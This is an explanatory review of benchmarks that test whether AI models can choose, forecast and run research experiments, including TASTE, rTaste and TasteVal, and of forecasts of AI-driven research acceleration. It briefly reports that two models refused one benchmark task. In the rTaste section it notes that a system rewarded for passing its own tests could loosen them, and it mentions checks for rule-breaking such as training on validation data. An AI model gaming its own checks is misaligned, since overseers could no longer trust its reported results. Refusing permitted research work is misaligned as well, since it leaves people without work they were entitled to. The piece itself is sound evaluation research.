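Expert preference is still the usual measure in fields where no test can settle which project was better. This is often the case in AI safety research, because much of it concerns risks from systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark for such research at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The benchmark measures how often a model prefers the same proposal as an experienced safety researcher.

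The team started from 93 proposals that people had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have prompted them, and the team added some more. For each of the 45 questions the team kept, the model wrote three new proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers were assigned to each question, and they then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

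The researchers agreed surprisingly little. Before the discussions, if one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference 53 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

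Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More often they disagreed about substance. They had different expectations of how a technique or a future AI system would behave (23 per cent), or they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of making progress (21 per cent).

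To give the benchmark a clear answer key, the team kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. The team also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with this key about 77 per cent of the time, though that estimate often combines scores from two different people, one for each proposal. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

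Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the answer key 60 per cent of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48 per cent at its lowest. No other model did clearly better than chance, not even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models of summer 2026 on other tasks. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the benchmark is too small to rank most of the models.

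Part of the gap between models and people seems to come from the models' focus on how well a proposal answers its question. The instructions told both people and models not to dwell on this, but the models' explanations often relied on it. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60 per cent come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

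That problem looks fixable, but fixing it might not improve a model's judgment in general. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators said it was unclear whether gains on one benchmark of this kind would carry over to others, and suspected that models would already be much stronger if such gains carried over easily.

The 92 pairs are also much easier than most real choices between proposals, because the team chose pairs where an expert was confident and the scores differed widely. In typical cases, the experts hardly agreed, so there was no shared preference for a model to learn. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark can't show whether the experts were right.

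### Choosing a question and designing a study

A dull question with a clever design can get the same overall score as an important question with a poor design. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) scored questions and designs separately, in a test they call SnyderBench. They gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist and Hall's former adviser. They then asked the models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics.

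Graders then compared the AI proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models, and others were PhD candidates who were not very familiar with Snyder's work. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach them more about something important.

The models' designs improved greatly. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, but almost all the leading models released from January 2026 onwards did better than Snyder. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which is weak evidence because the states may differ in many other ways. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or timing separates people or places that are otherwise alike. But the graders still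 often found the models' questions much less valuable than Snyder's.

The comparison of designs gives the models an advantage, because Snyder had to carry out his designs with whatever records existed, while a model can propose a perfect natural experiment without checking that anyone collected the data. Some of his papers were also decades old. The ideation-execution gap is a good reason to expect some of the winning designs to look worse once somebody tried to use them.

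The result on questions is harder to interpret, because the human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were good. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful target in a field as varied as political science, or that people value a question partly because a person asked it. The second explanation doesn't fit well with blind grading, unless the graders could often guess which proposals were human. The first is plausible, and if it's right, a model can't learn to pick "better" political science questions until people agree to some extent on what "better" means.

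### Why citations are a poor substitute

Citations avoid the need to recruit experts. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project from 2025, used them to test whether models could recognise influential research from a description of the idea. Its creators collected papers from early 2024 on improving language models through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. They kept 38 papers and ranked them by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations:

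V(t) = dC / dt

Here *C* is the total number of citations at time *t*. In practice the team fitted a straight line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months and used the slope. A paper that steadily gained 30 citations over ten months would have a velocity of 3 a month.

A language model reduced each abstract to its central idea and left out the results. Other models then compared the ideas two at a time, and the team used their choices to rank the ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at reproducing the citation ranking. They did no better when asked directly which paper had gained citations faster, so using a different criterion alone didn't explain their poor results. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much either.

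The models' poor results are only weak evidence that they lacked taste, because the test's own creators call citation velocity a flawed measure. A paper may collect citations because its authors are famous or could afford large experiments, and neither fact appears in a description of the idea. The test also had no human baseline, so experienced researchers might have done just as badly.

The test also used only published papers with at least 20 citations, so the models only had to separate successful work from very successful work. A research group mostly needs to avoid ideas that will fail, and the test included none of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results, which a system choosing what to work on next would not have.

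### Predicting which of two ideas will win

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can predict which of two already tested ideas worked better, without seeing the results. Each question describes the two ideas and a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks. In one example, the ideas are two methods of jailbreaking, or tricking a model into breaking its own rules, and the model must predict which method succeeds more often.

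One group of researchers expected language models to be good at telling which ideas are worth pursuing, because a model can read far more papers than any person and might pick up patterns that people miss. Without special training, though, leading models of the time such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than random guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers. The researchers attribute this to how people had been using the models, and they built a system to bring out the ability. They also tested it on unpublished projects from research on AI-generated ideas, whose results could not have been in any model's training text.

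Later work has found similar results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that a trained model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, robustly predicts which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark. The training data were pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which list competing methods' scores on the same benchmark. The small model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings is a similar case. Models therefore seem able to learn some of the skill of selecting ideas, at least where they have thousands of past results to learn from.

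Even a modest ability to pick the better idea would be useful. Suppose a group has ten pairs of ideas, where one idea in each pair works, and can test only one from each pair. Guessing would yield five successes on average, while a model that picked the working idea 70 per cent of the time would average seven with the same amount of computer time.

However, unlike a list of untested ideas, a leaderboard includes only methods that somebody thought were worth finishing and reporting. Newer methods also tend to score higher than older ones, so a model could do well partly by recognising which description sounds more recent. And the method that scores higher isn't always the better project. It might gain a tenth of a point at ten times the cost, while the other opens up a new line of research.

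### Can agents choose among their own experiments?

A system working alone has to judge ideas that it came up with itself. Kanke tested this in October 2026 with a study called rTaste, in which agents proposed experiments, predicted the results and ranked the experiments before anyone ran them. In tests such as TasteVal the agent receives a fixed problem, but here it also chose the question. The study went as follows:

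1. The agent received a recent paper on language processing, together with its code. There were seven such papers, all made public between 3 August and 24 September 2026, so the agents could find little follow-up work to repeat.
2. After searching the literature, the agent proposed five small experiments. For each one it stated a hypothesis and a "registered event", which was a particular number passing a particular threshold.
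3. The agent gave the probability of each event and ranked the five experiments from most to least worth pursuing. By this point it could no longer change the experiments.
4. A separate agent, which knew nothing of the ranking or the forecasts, wrote and ran the code for each experiment. It had one powerful processor for at most 45 minutes.
5. Software deleted the results and ran the code again on a fresh machine to see whether the event occurred.
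6. Three AI models audited each finished experiment. They judged whether it had followed its plan and produced valid evidence, and they rated its research value from 0 to 3.

Six models took part: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta. Each model worked on every paper twice, once alone and once as a team of several copies of itself. One of the 84 attempts produced nothing, which left 83 sets of five experiments, 415 in total. All but three ran successfully.

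The auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound and valuable. Two of the same models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had also found no close earlier work for these 194 in a separate search before the experiments ran. That is a good yield, but a follow-up to a paper only weeks old can easily be new. When Kanke gave the six models only the paper and asked them to list obvious follow-ups, 44 per cent of all the experiments matched an item on one of the lists. For one paper about faster text generation, all four larger models, alone and in teams, began with the same check of an argument in the appendix.

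At least two of three AI reviewers judged that only 73 of the 194 experiments also went beyond the paper and were not obvious. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of all the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper, whether or not they were also sound, valuable and new. But the reviewers more often recommended a larger study for experiments from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, so a less obvious experiment was not always more promising.

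#### The forecasts

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

B = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

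The agents scored 0.192, where lower is better. A simple rule that predicted the average success rate from the other six papers scored 0.240, so the agents had some idea of what would happen. However, reading the code and searching the literature gave them no measurable advantage over a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five plans. Averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models gave a slightly better score, 0.179.

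The agents set their own thresholds, so an accurate forecast doesn't make an experiment worth running. Four of the sets included a test of whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All four results supported the idea, but only three met their thresholds. Those three agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth had required 8. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter tests, and the events they specified occurred in only 25 per cent of their sound experiments, compared with 52 per cent for the two Claude models. A system rewarded for passing its own tests could easily improve its score by making them less strict.

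#### The rankings

The rankings come closest to testing whether agents can choose which idea to pursue. Agents ranked the experiment that the auditors valued most first in 38 per cent of cases, compared with the 20 per cent expected from picking one of the five at random. This looks like evidence of taste.

But picking the experiment that the agent had written down first worked almost as well as using the agent's ranking. That experiment was the auditors' favourite about 3 percentage points less often than the agent's first choice was, with an uncertainty range from 8 points more often to 15 points less often. The agents mostly ranked experiments in the order they had written them, and in 47 per cent of cases their first choice was the first experiment on their list. Their first choice was also sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick.

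The agents may still have had some judgment. People often write down their best idea first, and an agent may do some of its choosing while it drafts the list. But the study found no gain from separately comparing and ranking the five ideas, which is how a system would sort through thousands of proposals.

Safer experiments also tended to come earlier in the order. The experiment written first appeared on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for the fifth. The registered event occurred for 47 per cent of first choices and 29 per cent of last choices. An agent that spent its whole budget on its first choices would mostly confirm what people already expected.

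#### How far to trust the auditors

AI models made all of these quality judgments, and there was no human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were both auditors and contestants, though the auditors weren't told who had proposed each experiment. The auditors may well have shared the agents' preferences, since they too ranked obvious follow-ups higher. If so, the 38 per cent figure partly measures agreement between models, and human experts might have favoured different experiments.

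Kanke checked whether the auditors could spot mistakes by having another model plant a defect in copies of ten experiments. The majority of the auditors caught eight of the defects and raised no false alarms on the ten originals. The auditors agreed moderately well about research value but poorly about whether an experiment had followed its plan. Of the two models that judged novelty, one found 387 of the 415 experiments distinct from earlier work, while the other found only 298. The count of 194 good experiments could easily have been quite different with other judges.

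The agents also knew that every experiment would run however they ranked it, so they had little reason to rank carefully. The experiments were so small that five cost about $15 for an agent working alone and $24 for a team, including the cost of generating the ideas. At that price a group can test all five without ranking them, but not when each test means training a large model for weeks. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own experiments, and giving human researchers the same budget to see who spends it better.

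## How well do AI systems choose experiments on a given problem?

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) have already run a test close to the one Kanke suggests. In *TasteVal*, they gave AI models and human experts the same research problems and the same amount of computer time, then compared how far each got. The benchmark measures how well a model or a person decides which experiments to run, interprets the results and decides what to try next. It doesn't cover the choice of research direction, which Zhong and colleagues studied, because the problem is already set. TasteVal scores depend on how well the choices turn out, whereas Baig and colleagues scored models by their agreement with experts.

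### A model that designs and a model that codes

An AI system's success at research depends on both its ideas and its coding. To separate the two skills, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and never writes or runs experiment code. The Coder, Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, writes the programs, runs them and reports the measurements.

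The Coder isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model, and it must not help with the research. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed instead of guessing. Other models check the messages in both directions. They reject descriptions that are too vague or too close to code, and reports that contain research advice.

The eight tasks all involve text or images, and include choosing training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret to keep solutions out of future models' training data, so outsiders can't check how realistic the tasks are. They did publish one unused task. In it, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million of them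 to train a small model. The text includes 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, but all nine languages count equally in the score. The Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages, how strictly to filter out spam and menus, and how much computer time to spend testing these choices.

Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind companies use to train AI models. Only time when the chip is busy counts toward the 40 hours, so a model can think between experiments without using them up, but the whole attempt is limited to 120 hours. The Researcher sees how each submission scores on a validation set, a sample of data for measuring progress. The final score comes from a separate test set that the Researcher never sees.

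The 24 human experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature before starting. They directed the same Coder as the models and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

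That baseline is demanding because it is the best of several human attempts, while each model's result is its average over six attempts per task. But the baseline also depends a lot on which experts happened to take part, since each task had only three on average.

### Compute saved and final score

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach the same score

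If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. The model's choice of experiments has saved as much time as a chip twice as fast would have. A second chip of the same speed would help less, because it would allow more experiments at once but no extra rounds of learning from the results.

Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. If a model finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average to 1.

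This comparison doesn't work for very weak models, because any model that finishes below the expert's first submission would get the same multiplier on that task, however bad it was. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5 is closest to it in release date, then convert the result to the human scale. They assign the experts the release date of Claude Opus 4.8.

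The performance multiplier ignores how long the work took:

performance multiplier = (model's final score − naive score) / (expert's final score − naive score)

The naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution that any serious attempt should beat. If that solution scores 40, the expert 60 and the model 70, the performance multiplier is (70 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 1.5.

The table shows the results for some of the 20 models in the study, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

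| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
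| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

In the standard set-up, Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model whose whole interval lies above the human level. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 may be better than the experts, but they could also be slightly worse. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both refused one of the tasks. Leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 2.25.

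The models were also much cheaper. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computer time, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including pay. A group could therefore run about thirty attempts with the model for the price of one expert's attempt and keep the best.

### Why the two trends differ

Until GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and its pace has not changed significantly.

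Both trends can be right because progress on a fixed problem usually slows down. Suppose the expert reaches 90 per cent of their final score after 10 hours, 95 per cent after 20 and 100 per cent after 40. Three successive models each use 40 hours and finish at 90, 95 and 100 per cent of the expert's final score. Their performance multipliers rise by 11 per cent in total, from 0.90 to 0.95 to 1.00, while their compute multipliers rise fourfold, from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1. Once models get close to the expert's final score, small gains in score produce large gains in the compute multiplier.

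The results in the table fit this explanation. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by a factor of 1.6 and the compute multiplier by a factor of 8. Between the much weaker o1 and GPT-5, the performance multiplier more than doubled, while the compute multiplier rose by a factor of only 1.7. The sudden acceleration in December 2025 may therefore have occurred partly because models reached the flat part of the experts' curves, and not only because models began improving faster.

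The saving in computer time is real either way. The multiplier of 2.3 would matter to a company with more ideas than its chips can test. But a group that gives Claude Opus 5.5 the full 40 hours should expect the model's improvement over the naive solution to be only about 14 per cent larger than the best expert's.

The three-month figure is fairly robust to changes in the analysis. Jaffe and Sherburn left out tasks and models, changed the reference points and tried other ways of fitting the trend, and the typical estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Doubling was slower with shorter budgets. But all these checks use the same eight tasks, and the fast trend covers less than a year, or about three doublings.

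### What the models do with their GPU-hours

Older models such as o1 often found one solution that worked and then spent the rest of their time adjusting its settings. Newer models more often make progress late in an attempt. After the first 30 GPU-hours, 43 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts improved, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's.

The models still account for random variation less well than people do. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random starting values, so it couldn't tell a small improvement from luck. Doing the same in the arithmetic project would mean accepting the 1.3-point gap as a finding.

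This mistake doesn't lower a model's TasteVal score very much. If a model adopts a change that only seemed to help, its submission is probably about as good as before, and it mainly loses time. In a published paper, the same mistake would lead to a false claim. A model can therefore score higher than the experts while drawing worse conclusions from its experiments.

People and models also organised the work differently. In the baseline attempts, human experts proposed 49 experiments on average and cancelled about five. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled fewer than one. It tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. Bundling makes it harder to drop a bad idea halfway through, and Claude Fable 5.1 typically cancelled an experiment only when there was a bug.

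Some of these habits may be easy to change. In one variant, Claude Opus 5 had to keep working between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment, and it searched the literature more widely. This variant cost 53 per cent more. It was 1.38 times as efficient with computer time, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

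Splitting the work between two agents doesn't seem to have held the models back. When Claude Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its compute multiplier was 0.80, versus 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. Cheating doesn't appear to explain the best results either. Another model checked every attempt for broken rules, such as training on the validation data, and the researchers confirmed each case by hand. They found no violations in the final submissions of the four highest-scoring models.

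#### Predicting results

A Researcher that can predict how an experiment will turn out can use its GPU-hours on experiments with less certain results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability separately with 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. They gave models the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments from the same attempt and their scores, and asked them to predict the new score.

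Each prediction's error was divided by the amount scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next, so a prediction that was wrong by 1 point when scores had typically changed by 2 had an error of 0.5. Always predicting the previous score gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because training and scoring involve some chance. The best models' average error is about halfway between those two figures.

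The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If that trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap around October 2030. This progress is much more gradual than the recent rise in the compute multiplier, so better predictions may explain only part of that rise. Kanke's agents were also only moderately good at forecasting their own experiments.

#### Combining and inventing

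Jaffe and Sherburn also examined whether the winning solutions contained new ideas. They took 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and put each one into one of four classes:

- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- Composed submissions combine known components in a way that nobody has published.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one borrowed component.
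- Invented submissions contain at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions was invented. Claude Fable 5 also labelled about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed and rejected ones, and found no inventions. Most submissions with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most above that were composed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol.

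The human experts didn't invent any methods either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. Combining known methods was enough to set the baseline, and 40 hours on one chip is very little time to develop a new method. The result therefore can't show whether people invent methods better than models do, but it does show that a model can reach expert level on these tasks without inventing anything. Whether research can keep accelerating on small improvements like these is a separate debate.

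### Hiding the score

A TasteVal task normally comes with a quick and reliable measure of success. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the validation set closely resembles the test set. Researchers, however, often have to devise their own measure of progress, which may be misleading.

To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks. They told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how the software calculated it, and gave it no validation data or validation scores. Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the score visible and might have lost just as much under the same conditions.

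Both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every attempt. Claude Opus 5 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. Claude Opus 5's method is better research practice, but even this version of the task is easier than an open question, because there was still a definite score to guess at and someone else had decided that a higher score was worth having.

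### Choosing the next step in real research

Anthropic tested models on decisions from its own researchers' work, where there was often no score. For *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, it collected sessions from January to March in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark.

Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. Various models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's suggestion was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April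 2026.

Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so these figures don't mean that the models choose better than researchers in general. Anthropic acknowledges this and describes the human choices as a yardstick for comparing models over time. In a footnote, it reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, where the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

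A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Let *d* be the share of a researcher's decisions that are detours, and assume that all the others are strong moves. The model's overall win rate would then be

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

This exceeds one half only if *d* is more than about 0.68, meaning that the researcher working with the model takes a detour at more than two-thirds of decisions. Real sessions also contain many moves that are neither detours nor especially strong, and Anthropic gives no figure for those.

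Hindsight also affects both results, because the judge had information about how the researcher's choice worked out, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. After a detour, the judge was comparing a known mistake with a plan that might have worked, which would favour the model. Si and colleagues found a similar problem with research proposals, which reviewers rated higher before anyone had carried them out. After a strong move, hindsight would favour the researcher. The true gap between the two sets of moments may therefore be smaller than 64 versus 20 per cent.

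The improvement between models is more convincing, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments with the same kind of judge. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the rise from 51 to 64 per cent is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A judge from the same family of models might also rate suggestions more highly when they resemble its own, and newer Claude models may be more likely to produce such suggestions. The 20 per cent result shows that the judge doesn't favour models regardless of the facts, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias.

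### What a forecast has to assume

If better choices of experiments save computer time and AI systems make those choices, each improvement in AI could help produce the next. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, includes this effect. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), only some of the model's parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the guess about research taste with their own measurement to see the effect on the model's results.

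The forecasting model relates taste to general capability. Jaffe and Sherburn measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI gives each model. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier on TasteVal has doubled with every 4.6-point increase on this index. The parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project set in August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points.

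The substitution raised the probability of a "taste-only singularity" from 51 to 88 per cent. In this scenario, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. The median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. However, the 95 per cent interval for the TasteVal measurement runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so the data don't rule out Kokotajlo's original figure.

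Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that the fast trend will continue. So far, models have improved by getting better at tuning and adapting known methods, and progress could slow if further gains require new ideas. It could also speed up if AI companies start training models specifically to choose experiments well, which they may not be doing yet.

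Another assumption is that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as it does on TasteVal. Frontier research uses far more chips, runs many experiments at once and rarely has such a clear measure of success. These differences don't necessarily affect the rate of improvement. For example, if hiding the score halves every model's multiplier, the trend keeps the same slope but runs about three months behind. The two models in the hidden-score test lost similar proportions of their multipliers, but two models on four tasks are very weak evidence about the rate of improvement.

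The calculation also assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, including problem choice, improve as fast as the part it measures. This is the hardest assumption to defend, because nobody has a reliable measure of how well a model chooses problems. In Hall and Myers's test, models overtook a leading political scientist at designing studies, but graders still often found the models' questions much less valuable. If problem choice improves more slowly, Jaffe and Sherburn's dates for this version of the forecast are too early.

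On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project announced in the title of an update that an intelligence explosion now looked likely in 2027, so the 2030 date this comparison starts from no longer represents the group's view.

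## How much research can AI systems carry out alone when success can be scored?

TasteVal measures how well a model chooses experiments, but a separate agent writes and runs all the code. Other tests give one agent the whole job, with a computer, a budget and a score to improve. This is the easiest setting for independent execution, because the agent can use the score to check whether each change helped, and researchers can use it to check whether the agent succeeded.

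The group with the small arithmetic model could run such a test by giving an agent the model and the web text and asking it to raise the model's arithmetic score as high as it can. Nobody would have to read the agent's reasoning. The agent also wouldn't have to explain why the score rose or check that its method works on a second model, though the group would want both before publishing.

### Contests, engineering tasks and replications

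The best-known early tests date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. In each contest, an agent gets any medal its entry would have won against the human competitors. In the original tests, the best agent earned at least a bronze in 16.9 per cent of the contests.

METR's RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster on a GPU. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained much less from extra time.

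PaperBench, also from OpenAI, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent in the original tests scored 21 per cent. A language model marks the work against a list of 8,316 requirements, so the score depends partly on the marker, unlike a measurement of how fast a program runs.

In more recent tests, agents often have to improve on methods that experts have already refined. AI4AI-Bench, released in August 2026, gives an agent ten research codebases and four hours on a GPU to make the training algorithm measurably better. Vaughan (2026) reports that agents managed this sometimes but not reliably, and that whether they could even attempt it depended almost entirely on how much thinking the settings allowed.

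A visible score can also mislead an agent that works for a long time. If an agent tries 300 versions of the web text and keeps the one that does best on the same 200 arithmetic questions, part of the winning version's lead will come from luck with those questions and will disappear on new ones. Bespoke Labs, an AI company, designed its AutoResearchExam benchmark to account for this. Agents work on its 29 tasks for 24 hours and see their scores on validation data, but the benchmark grades them on how quickly they improve on a hidden test.

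#### Long runs without help

Agents can now work unaided for far longer than a day. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent must recreate a complete program without seeing the original code and match its output exactly, including on hidden tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recreated 56 per cent of the programs. It recreated gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, while a human engineer would take 2 to 17 weeks.

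The 19-day run in the headline cost $2,600 and was on one of the largest programs. No model solved any task in the largest category, so a long run isn't evidence of success. The successful runs are evidence about programming more than about research, because the original program defines exactly what the new one should do. The programs are also open source, so the models may have seen some of the code in training. Epoch AI's first checks suggested that memorized code didn't account for most of the results, but couldn't rule out that it helped.

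### Improving a training run

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an agent a task much closer to everyday machine-learning research. He had spent months tuning by hand how he trained a small model at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent then worked on it for one night and found adjustments he had missed.

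The agent repeatedly proposes a change, edits the code, trains the model briefly and keeps the change if the measurement improves. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a run of about two days in which the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. The kept changes together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11 per cent.

This works because each trial takes only minutes and ends in a number. Most people would give up long before the 700th attempt when only one in 35 succeeds. But with so many attempts, some useless changes will look helpful by chance. If just 3 per cent did, the agent would collect about 20 false improvements, as many as it kept in total. Karpathy answers that the changes added up when he combined them and that they improved his wider project, which flukes probably wouldn't do.

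Karpathy thinks researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measure exists. He doesn't expect progress on such tasks to carry over smoothly to other work, and says that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse". Someone also has to choose a good measure. In NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, an agent invented a visual counting task and trained a small model on it, raising the model's accuracy from 25.0 to 96.9 per cent. Because the agent created the task itself, this is good evidence that it can get a training process working, but weak evidence that the model can count objects in other pictures.

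#### What the improvements cost

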